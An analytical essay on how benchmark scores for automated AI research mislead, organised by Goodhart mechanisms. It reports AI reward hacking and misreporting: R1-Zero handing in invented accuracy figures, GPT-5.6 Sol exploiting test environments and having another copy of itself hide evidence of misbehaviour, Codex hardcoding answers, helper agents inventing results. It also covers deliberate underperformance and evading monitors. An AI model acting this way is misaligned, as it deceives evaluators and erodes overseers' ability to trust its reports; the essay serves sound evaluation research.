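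Secrecy therefore works by changing what developers expect to be tested on. If every laboratory knows that nobody can grade the choice of a research question, hiding the task list gives laboratories no reason to improve at choosing one. An evaluator would first have to find a credible way to test that ability, even if only occasionally.

Private tasks also leak information every time the evaluator uses them. Truong and colleagues show that if the evaluator reveals m of N possible tasks, the limit on the loss grows to 4 · B · m/(m + N). With 400 possible tasks, the limit stops guaranteeing anything after about 133 have been revealed. An evaluator can recover by finding gaps in its coverage and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight underlying skills, which they estimated from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. The simulated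 evaluator began with tasks covering only four of the skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected its coverage by 10% or 20% per round, the loss peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is what many benchmarks do by default.

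These results are theorems and simulations, with no observations of how laboratories behave, and two of their assumptions are doubtful here. The developer in the game cares only about its published score, but a laboratory that wants an automated researcher also has reason to train abilities that no evaluator tests. The simulation also gives a model a fixed capacity, so getting better at one skill means getting worse at another. In real training, a model that learns to debug one kind of program may well become better at debugging others.

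### What if the training works?

The main objection to treating the scores of models trained on similar tasks as inflated is that those models have been practising research. Running experiments and debugging training code are a large part of what AI researchers do, and the suites consist of such work because their designers wanted to measure it. Someone who prepares for a driving test by driving on real roads for a year becomes a better driver. On this view, a laboratory that trains its models for the suites is building the ability the scores are meant to detect, and outsiders who discount those scores will dismiss a correct warning.

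The money involved strengthens the objection. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. A company is unlikely to spend that much only to raise benchmark scores. Dismissing a real warning could also do more harm than believing an inflated score.

Whether the score keeps its meaning depends on how much of the gain carries over to a fresh suite. In the invented example, let s be the share of a score gain that comes from skill. Research ability then rises by s times the gain, while the old relation predicts a rise of 0.8 times the gain. The score doesn't run ahead as long as

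s ≥ Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(knack)) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

If the knack is useless on new tasks, a fresh suite measures s directly. A model that gains 30 points on the old suite would have to gain at least 24 on the fresh one for its research ability to have improved as much as the old score implied. If it gained only 15, the objection that training had made the model better at research would still be right, but the improvement would be smaller than implied. The threshold is lower for a suite that predicted s less well from the start. With a knack variance of 1, the old relation would already have discounted high scores by half, so a gain of 15 points on the fresh suite would be enough.

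An evaluator could estimate this threshold without measuring research. If the knacks for the two suites are independent and vary equally, the threshold equals the correlation between untrained models' scores on the two suites. Training could also improve judgement, in which case less of the gain would need to come from skill.

Passing the test isn't conclusive, because a fresh suite has the same format as the old one. Suppose a 30-point gain consists of 10 points of general skill, 15 points of skill with the format and 5 points that depend on the particular tasks. The model gains 25 points on the fresh suite, or 83% of the original gain, which is over the threshold. But its research improves by only 10 points' worth, where the old relation predicts 24. A new suite in a different format would reveal this, since the model would gain only 10 points there. Truong and colleagues point to this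 weakness in same-format suites, because adding new questions of one type doesn't reveal that a model has specialised in that type.

Published evidence shows that some of the gain carries over. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 invent small machine-learning research tasks, each with starter code, a grader and, where needed, a real dataset. Of 1,000 topics, 555 became working tasks, and GPT-5 never beat the starter code on 195 of those. The team then trained small Qwen models to imitate GPT-5's better attempts. Their scores on MLGym, an existing suite, rose by 5.7% to 9.1% depending on the model's size. The largest model's score on a separate suite, MLAgentBench, rose from 0.126 to 0.420.

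The training tasks used MLGym's format, so part of the first gain may come from familiarity with it. The second gain is harder to explain that way, though it is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 over three test runs. These small models also learned from a much stronger model and may have picked up its general working habits. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so its results could be quite different.

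Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, report that after reinforcement learning on research tasks, agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters outperformed open models with 48 and 120 billion on held-out benchmarks. This supports the objection better, since the agents had not simply practised the test. But the method adds another imperfect measure, because a language model predicts how well most solutions would score. To save time, the team runs only about a tenth of the groups of solutions. They prove that a consistent bias in the predictions can leave an error that further training won't remove, so they use the real runs to correct it.

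Avalon-M1's average score on its 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, with gains on 12 of them. The benchmarks cover mathematics, finance and health as well as coding and research, so we can't tell from the average how much better the model became at machine-learning research. Zarov and colleagues say that trends on training and test environments were similar, but they don't report the training and test gains on a common scale.

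All three results support the claim that training on research-like tasks builds some general ability. None of them gives the share of the gain that carried over, so they don't show whether it is above or below 80%. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the same model before and after training on three suites: the one it trained toward, a fresh one in the same format, and a fresh one in a different format.

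## Adversarial Goodhart: models and developers with goals of their own

Training affects how a model behaves in a test as well as what it can do. A model that was rewarded for passing thousands of tests may try to pass the next one by any means. The company that trained it may also want a particular result, for commercial reasons or to stay below a safety threshold. In both cases, the score can become a worse measure of research ability because an agent other than the evaluator is influencing it.

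### Steering a measure and being paid for it

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures into two kinds. In cobra effects, the regulator's reward drives the agent's behavior. In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which measure the regulator will select on and makes its own selection first.

Their model of adversarial misalignment adds a quantity X to the regulator's goal and multiplies the agent's goal by the same X:

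M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Here M_R and G_R are the regulator's measure and goal, and M_A and G_A are the agent's. Suppose that an evaluator's score is research ability plus a bonus that graders unknowingly give to long reports. A company earns more from models that use a lot of computing time. It submits only models that either write long reports and use a lot of computing time or write short reports and use little. About half of the submitted models still use little computing time. But the evaluator picks the highest scorer, which probably writes long reports and therefore uses the computing time that earns the company more.

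Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a real case of this from electricity markets. Some grids set prices with a known optimisation procedure, so an owner of power plants can time their maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

In the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The agent then looks for a cause of the measure that was constant or unobserved when people first compared the measure with the goal. An unchanged test can therefore become a worse measure because models improve. Suppose a task suite keeps its expected answers in a folder that the agent can read. While models are too weak to look there, the folder has no effect on scores, and a relation between score and ability fitted to those models is sound. A stronger model opens the folder and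 scores higher, so the old relation overstates its ability.

### Does a model trained for reward have a goal?

A bank that shifts its deposits to make money clearly has goals of its own, but it is less clear that a language model does when it copies the answers to a test.

One can describe such a model without mentioning goals. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. On this view, the model did what the test rewarded, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the test or trained the model on it.

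*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* takes a middle position. It assumes only that the agent behaves *as if* it were maximising a mixture of what the evaluators reward and what they really want. Let w be the true value of some quality of the work and r the reward that evaluators attach to it. The agent then acts as though the quality were worth

λ · r + (1 − λ) · w

if the evaluators check it, and only (1 − λ) · w if they don't. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. In principle, researchers could estimate it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without an evaluation.

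Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally valuable qualities, working code and sound analysis, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The suite checks only the code. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent gives the code a weight of 1 and the analysis a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, it divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 80% goes to the code. An even split would produce the best work overall. Compared with that, the agent's suite score is 26% higher and its work as a whole is 5% worse.

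The paper proves that, in general, unchecked qualities never receive more effort than they should, and the total value of the work is always below the best achievable with the same effort. In the example, an agent with 11% more effort available would make up the whole loss. A model's score can therefore greatly overstate its research ability while that ability is also improving.

The paper also concludes that hacking gets steadily worse as agents gain tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools create 55 qualities and twenty create 210. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool covers 55% of the qualities with ten tools and 29% with twenty. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's first theorem, which doesn't show that less coverage means more distortion. In the square-root example with many qualities, checking half of them loses 5% of the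 value and checking a tenth loses only 3.5%, because the agent has fewer places to move its effort to. The conclusion holds if the few checks carry most of the reward, which is plausible when a whole project earns one pass or fail.

Some evidence suggests that training for reward makes models more likely to take shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as files containing precomputed answers. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them in 0.6% of its runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both are also older models.

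In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never loaded the submitted model, and handed in invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale like this, usually about efficiency. These exploits look more like a habit of getting work to pass than a plan against the evaluator.

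Other behaviour is harder to explain as a habit. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that only follows the wording of its task has no obvious reason to do that. METR was still somewhat reassured, because the misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. It says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

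These failures count as adversarial even in the weak "as if" sense, because the score breaks in the same way whether or not the model wants anything. The remedy, however, depends on whether the model has goals of its own. Closing the loopholes should be enough if the model only follows the wording of the test, but if it has a goal that persists between tests, closing the visible loopholes may leave hidden ones. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an AI example of this stronger kind, in which a system does what people want only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. A model with lasting goals could also have reason to underperform deliberately, and its score would then understate its ability.

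### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

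METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating runs as successes raises the horizon above 270 hours, and discarding them gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

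All three readings are guesses about what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. Let a be the share of runs that pass honestly, c the share that cheat, and q the chance that a cheating run would have passed honestly if it had tried. The success rate that METR would like to know is

p = a + c · q

Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Discarding the cheating runs assumes they would have passed as often as the others.

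Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, passing honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as passes. If this were the only task, and the fitted curve had the slope of 0.7 used earlier for METR's suite, the horizon would be about 5, 16 or 54 hours. The treatment of four runs can therefore change the estimated horizon elevenfold.

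The lowest reading may understate the model's ability because a run that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Thaman's results give this some support. When he made his test environments harder to exploit, for example by locking away files the agents didn't need, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share with correct results, which he checked by recomputing them, fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the agents had needed their shortcuts to get correct results, that share should have fallen further, although some of the exploiting runs may have failed anyway.

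But his tasks had a limit of 15 minutes. When he made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts alone, all 13 models exploited the shortcuts more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Models seem to cheat more when they are less likely to succeed honestly, so q is probably lower on METR's longest tasks, which matter most for the horizon.

The highest reading assumes that the model could have completed every task on which it cheated. But extracting the expected answer from hidden source code takes a different skill from writing the software that the task asked for. Of the three readings, this one most clearly overstates research ability. For the middle reading, METR discarded the cheating runs, which left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. That is why that reading's interval is so wide. If the model cheated mainly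 on tasks it would have failed, the middle reading is too high as well.

Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and scaffold prompts affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different cheating rate for the same model.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it had to set its own score aside when judging whether the model could automate AI research, which is the question such scores are supposed to answer. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

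### Tracing a score back to a shortcut

METR looked for cheating in its own suite, while Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and two universities, audited benchmarks built by others. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* examined 2,385 traces (records of agents' runs) from 15 benchmarks.

Their audit flags an agent only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut to a high score, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent passes if it reads a hidden file but doesn't use it, or if it copies leaked labels but gets no credit for them. The audit also flags an empty submission that received full marks, but that failure is a bug in the grader and isn't adversarial, because the agent did nothing strategic.

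One case the audit flags is an AutoLab task about sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list. The best known solution has 60 comparisons and is publicly documented. The agent got full marks by writing down the published design, with no sign that it had searched for one. Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is for. A researcher who looked up the answer would be doing the job well, but the score would overstate what the agent can do if people read it as evidence of discovery.

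The share of traces with a credited shortcut varied greatly between benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found one in 24 of 36 AutoLab traces and in 67% of the traces from Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. The share was 21.7% or lower in every other group and zero in five, including 139 traces from MLS-Bench, a suite of machine-learning problems. Five groups contained only traces that the team had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

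The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 runs, or 59%, and the audit traced 65% of those passes to a shortcut. If all of the shortcut passes counted as failures, its pass rate would drop to about 21%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, that may be too harsh, because GPT-5.5 could have solved some of those problems without copying.

Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score on the same task without the shortcut. They could do this in only five cases, and the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. The empty submission had the largest inflation. Two of the five cases came from another team's account of faults it found while building its own benchmark, and one was a probe that Shao and colleagues built. The smallest inflation, from Frontier Science, is the difference between the average score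 of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Runs that found the paper may also have differed in other ways. The range therefore shows how much a working shortcut can inflate a score, but gives little idea of how inflated a typical score is.

The audit relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to read selected evidence from each trace and decide whether all three parts were present. A separate step checked that the evidence it cited existed. On 53 Frontier Science traces that people had labelled, GPT-5.5 caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two others, so the true rate of copying is probably higher than the reported rate. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models whose Frontier Science runs the team audited. A model may be less likely to flag reasoning like its own, though the audit found similar rates for both models.

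In another probe, a timing test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measured run. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up, so the measured run only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is standard practice, so someone reading only the code might see nothing wrong. Research-engineering suites that time an agent's code are vulnerable to the same shortcut.

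### Two agents and one open metric

The audit describes shortcuts after the fact, but Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, watched them appear in an automated research loop. In such a loop, an agent edits a program, measures the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats without supervision. The task came from a real product that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. Given an imperfect transcript of a recitation, the program had to identify the verses, divide the text between them, and reject recordings that weren't recitation. The score added up the errors on these three parts, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

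The team gave the same blank file and instructions to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and to OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. In this first study the agents could see the data they were scored on, and the failure report printed the expected answers. Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude averaged 0.0783, about ten times worse, since lower is better.

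Codex gained most of its lead late. Both agents arrived at the same general algorithm, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude's runs stopped at about that point, and Claude called its remaining errors "structurally unwinnable". Codex continued and began to write the answers to individual recordings into its code, which the instructions did not forbid. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, and Claude's contained none.

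In the second study, the team held out 107 of the 258 recordings for a hidden test, removed the expected answers from the failure report, told both agents about the hidden test, and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoded answers disappeared. Codex still did better on the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121 on identifying and dividing the verses.

This figure leaves out the third part of the score. One Codex run failed to reject a recording that wasn't recitation, and that mistake alone added 0.5 because the test contained only two such recordings. On the full score Codex averaged 0.251 and Claude 0.121, but the difference isn't statistically significant and comes entirely from one recording. Excluding that part is reasonable if one also reports that Claude rejected such recordings every time.

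The open metric misleadingly made Codex look ten times as good as Claude at this task. But dismissing Codex as a cheat because of its hardcoded answers would also have been a mistake, because the held-out test showed that its underlying algorithm was at least as good as Claude's. The best agent-built program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, and the team's own hand-built system, which nobody had tuned to this metric, scored 0.760. The agent's program now runs in the product.

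The change between the studies resembles the cobra effect in reverse, because Codex stopped memorising once memorising no longer improved its score. The team can't say which of its four changes did this, although hiding the answers and scoring on unseen recordings both make memorisation useless. Codex still fitted its program too closely to the visible data under the new set-up. Its runs had an average error of 0.020 on the recordings it could see, and the error was about 0.064 higher on the hidden ones, again leaving out the missed rejection. Claude's error rose by about 0.052, so by this measure the two agents overfitted by similar amounts.

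Both agents faced the same incentive in the first study, but only Codex memorised, so the incentive can't explain everything. Their earlier training presumably gave them different habits. Askarbekuly and colleagues warn against treating these as fixed traits of the two products, since each agent had three runs on one task, and the two agents ran on different days. Both agents also used channels that nobody had meant to provide. In two early runs, Claude saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory, and a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version-control files. The team discarded the contaminated runs of the second study and reran them in separate copies of the project.

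### Developers who want a high score, and a low one

AI laboratories have clear reasons to want high scores. They publish scores in launch announcements, and OpenAI has said publicly when it expects to have an automated AI researcher, so a rising score makes the company look on schedule. There are also documented cases of companies acting on these incentives, including Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena.

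Safety frameworks can reverse the incentive, giving a laboratory a reason to want a low score. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and a laboratory whose model crosses such a threshold has committed to burdensome precautions. The easiest way to get a low score is weak elicitation. An evaluator can allow few attempts, use a generic scaffold, set a short time limit or leave the prompts untuned, and still truthfully say that it ran the test. The effect can be very large, as GPT-4o's MLE-bench results with different scaffolds showed.

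Suppose a laboratory gains one unit of benefit for every point it reports but loses 20 units if it reports 60 or more. If its model would score 50, it has every reason to push the score up. If its model would score 70 with full effort, reporting that score is worth 50 units after the penalty, while a half-hearted test that produced 59 would be worth 59, so the laboratory prefers the weaker test. Above 79, it is better off reporting the full score again. The incentive to understate is therefore strongest for models just over the threshold, which are the ones it is most important to catch.

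This changes if the laboratory advertises with one suite and checks for danger with another. A low safety score then doesn't hurt its publicity, and it has a reason to test every model above 60 weakly. The advertised score may overstate research ability in the same month that the safety score understates it. Real thresholds also depend more on judgement than on fixed numbers. METR based its view that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's threshold on several kinds of evidence, so a developer could influence the conclusion by choosing which evidence to share.

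The argument about low scores rests on incentives, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a laboratory deliberately weakening a test of AI research ability. Weak elicitation also has innocent causes, since a thorough test takes money and staff, and an outside evaluator with a small budget may understate a model's ability without meaning to. Equally weak elicitation lowers the score by the same amount whether or not it is deliberate.

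The arrangements between laboratories and evaluators are better documented. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR accepted the same terms for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

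The same evaluation contains evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted METR to underestimate its model. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a second version of the model that it called "railfree", and a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. It also shared reports of the model's misbehaviour inside the company. A developer that wanted a low estimate would have had little reason to share this information and access.

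In the terms of *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a company that mainly wants an automated researcher has a low λ, which limits how much it will distort its training to raise a score. But it can still publish a flattering or modest score while its staff use a more accurate private estimate.

Outsiders are more likely to discover an overstated score than an understated one. Customers who buy a model because of its scores will notice if it can't do the work. To correct an understated score, someone else has to test the same model with more effort, and they need access to it first. Laboratories can use a model in their own research before they release it, so an understated score may go uncorrected during that time.

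## Which mechanism dominates when laboratories train toward the scores

One score can contain all four kinds of error. A laboratory may train its model on tasks like those in the suite, report the checkpoint that scored highest partly by luck, and use a grader that the model can fool. To say which error matters most, an evaluator has to divide the gap between the score and the model's actual ability among the four mechanisms, and the answer depends partly on the order in which the evaluator corrects the errors.

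### Dividing the gap

The gap is f(S) − A, the ability that a score used to imply minus the ability actually present. Suppose an evaluator corrects the reported score S in three steps. S₁ is the model's average over repeat runs on the same tasks. S₂ is its average after the evaluator has audited the runs and closed the shortcuts. S₃ is its average on a fresh suite, with the shortcuts still closed. Then

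gap = [f(S) − f(S₁)] + [f(S₁) − f(S₂)] + [f(S₂) − f(S₃)] + [f(S₃) − A]

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is always exact. The first bracket is the regressional part, the second is the adversarial part and the third is the causal part. The last bracket contains the extremal part, which appears when the old relation no longer holds at S₃, and anything the earlier tests missed, such as a skill that helps only with the suite's format.

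In the earlier example, the laboratory's new model scores 80%. Under the old relation, researchers accept a share of projects equal to half the suite score, so they should accept 40% of this model's projects. Suppose they accept 24%, which is 16 points below the prediction. The 80% came from the best of several checkpoints, and repeat runs average 76%. In some runs the model copied answers from a file, and without access to the file it scores 74%. On a fresh suite it scores 60%.

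The old rule of one half converts those three scores to 38%, 37% and 30%. Luck therefore accounts for 2 points of the gap, shortcuts for 1 and training for 7. The last 6 points would be extremal Goodhart if the true relation is curved. The curve used earlier, 0.55 · S − 0.0025 · S², fits the older models about as well as the rule of one half, and at a score of 60% it gives 24% rather than 30%.

Now suppose that the evaluator already knows about the bend and corrects for it first. At a score of 80% the curve gives 28%, so the extremal part is 12 points. The other three corrections then move along the curve from 28% to 24%, and training accounts for about 3 of those 4 points. The model and the gap are the same, but training is the largest part in the first order and the bend is the largest in this one. The first order is better here because the curve describes what an honest score means, so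 the evaluator should make the other three corrections before applying it.

Sometimes neither order is better. Suppose a model could either copy the answers to ten tasks from a file or remember them from training. Locking the file doesn't change the score, because the model remembers the answers. Switching to a fresh suite that also leaves its answers accessible doesn't change the score either, because the model copies them. Doing both lowers the score by ten tasks, and the whole drop is attributed to whichever cause is tested second. An evaluator could run the tests in both orders and average the results, which would attribute five tasks to each cause.

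The adversarial part can also be negative, if the first test understated what the model could do. For example, if a better scaffold raised the model's honest score from 74% to 78%, the second bracket would be f(76) − f(78), or −1 point.

| Mechanism | Direction of the error | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Overstates ability when a developer reports its best result, understates it when it reports its lowest | Repeat runs of the chosen version | Report only the later runs |
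| Extremal | Overstates ability if long research needs skills that short tasks omit, understates it near a ceiling | Longer or harder tasks, compared with real projects | Check the relation again at the new scores and replace full suites |
| Causal | Usually overstates ability, but can slightly understate it if training builds general skill | A fresh suite before and after training, preferably in a second format | Draw private tasks at random and train on a broader range of work |
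| Adversarial | Overstates ability when a model or company wants a high score, understates it when either wants a low one | Audited runs, and several scaffolds and prompts | Close shortcuts and give outside evaluators full access |

An evaluator who can run only one test should probably choose the fresh suite, because it removes both the luck of the winning run and most of the effect of training on particular tasks. The drop in score then reflects both, so the evaluator should not attribute all of it to training.

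### An early attempt to separate the parts

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI fitted curves to the damage done by optimisation and related the terms of those curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its rating, which they called the gold reward, as the true goal. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

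They measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold reward R followed

R = d · (α − β · d) for the best of n answers

R = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

The α term is the steady gain. The amount by which α falls short of the slope of the smaller model's own score can be read as regressional error. The team attributed β mostly to extremal error, because optimisation moves the answers outside the range the smaller reward model learned from. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and would return to its starting value at d = 5. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for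 up to 60,000.

The two terms can't separate all four mechanisms. The team expected causal error to look like regressional error in their data, so α would include both. They expected no adversarial error because their models weren't capable of strategizing against the reward model, and they warned that the laws might break down once models were. The experiment also didn't measure any difference between the large model's ratings and what people want.

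"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also considers what would happen if developers kept retraining the reward model on new answers during optimisation. Under its assumptions, retraining k times adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward but leaves the part that depends on α unchanged. A laboratory that compared its suite with real projects after each new model would benefit similarly, because it would learn sooner of a bend in the relation between the two. Its reported scores would still include luck and the effects of narrow training.

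In their 2026 experiments, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used the same kind of reward model with more data. There seems to be no published experiment that separates the four mechanisms on a research suite.

### Six days on an unpublished question

The corrections above still require measuring A by giving a model real research and having experts judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that had not yet been made public, so the agent could not have seen the answer in training or looked it up. They then asked the unpublished paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

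They prefer this to sending AI-written papers to blind peer review, which is very noisy. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also easily generate many papers, submit them all and report only the acceptances, which would be another regressional failure.

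The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the structure and control of the personas that language models take on, and one on detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question for six days in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and web access. The papers' authors scored its work on the first question 2 out of 6, a rejection, and its work on the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

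The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The team fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did none of the research work. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators, who study these systems, had been too pessimistic about the engineering and expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

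The research went badly. The agent on the first question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the second considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

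Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and spent so much on testing hypotheses that it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

Two graded papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they have released the reviews and most of the records. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than both models the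 team tested.

On rough assumptions, a time horizon was about right for whole research projects and too low for engineering, so the results don't show that every research-automation score was too high. Suppose that a model has a 16-hour time horizon, that METR's curve has the slope of 0.7 used earlier, and that each question would take a researcher about 500 hours. The curve then gives the model an 8% chance of success, so one could have predicted these failures from its time horizon. If the engineering alone would take a person 100 hours, the curve gives 22%, yet the agents completed it every time. The hours are guesses and the runs are few. A nearly perfect score on CORE-Bench, where models reproduce published results, would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that models could also produce publishable results of their own.

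### Four answers about what dominates

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. For it to dominate research scores too, laboratories or models have to respond to scores as British banks responded to monetary policy, and their response has to change scores more than luck, training or a change of range does.

The first premise is true for outsiders, since laboratories have already optimised every frontier model that outsiders see. The evidence on the second premise is divided. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon went from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted the model's cheating runs, a much larger error than luck usually causes. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their runs. In their Codex run, the same model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative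 result instead of inventing a positive one.

The grader probably explains much of this difference. METR's tasks have automatic checks that a model can exploit, whereas an expert who had spent months on the question would read the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues also defined reward hacking narrowly, as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data, and some of their collaborators thought settling early on a negative result came close to it. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which was told to check the helpers' work, caught all five. The adversarial part of the gap therefore seems to depend heavily on the suite. It could be the largest part on a suite with a weak grader and close to zero on another.

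The case that extremal Goodhart dominates starts with saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models take months to saturate evaluations designed to challenge them for years. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because systems can start behaving very differently with little or no warning. But scores on a saturated suite usually understate ability, so saturation could be the largest error at the frontier without supporting the common worry that scores exaggerate ability.

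When models saturate a test suite, decisions also come to depend on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6. Models had already saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. If half of all eligible staff would answer yes to a question, the share answering yes in a random sample of 16 would have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Noise is the easiest of the four errors to correct on a suite, but it becomes a serious problem again when such a small survey replaces the suite.

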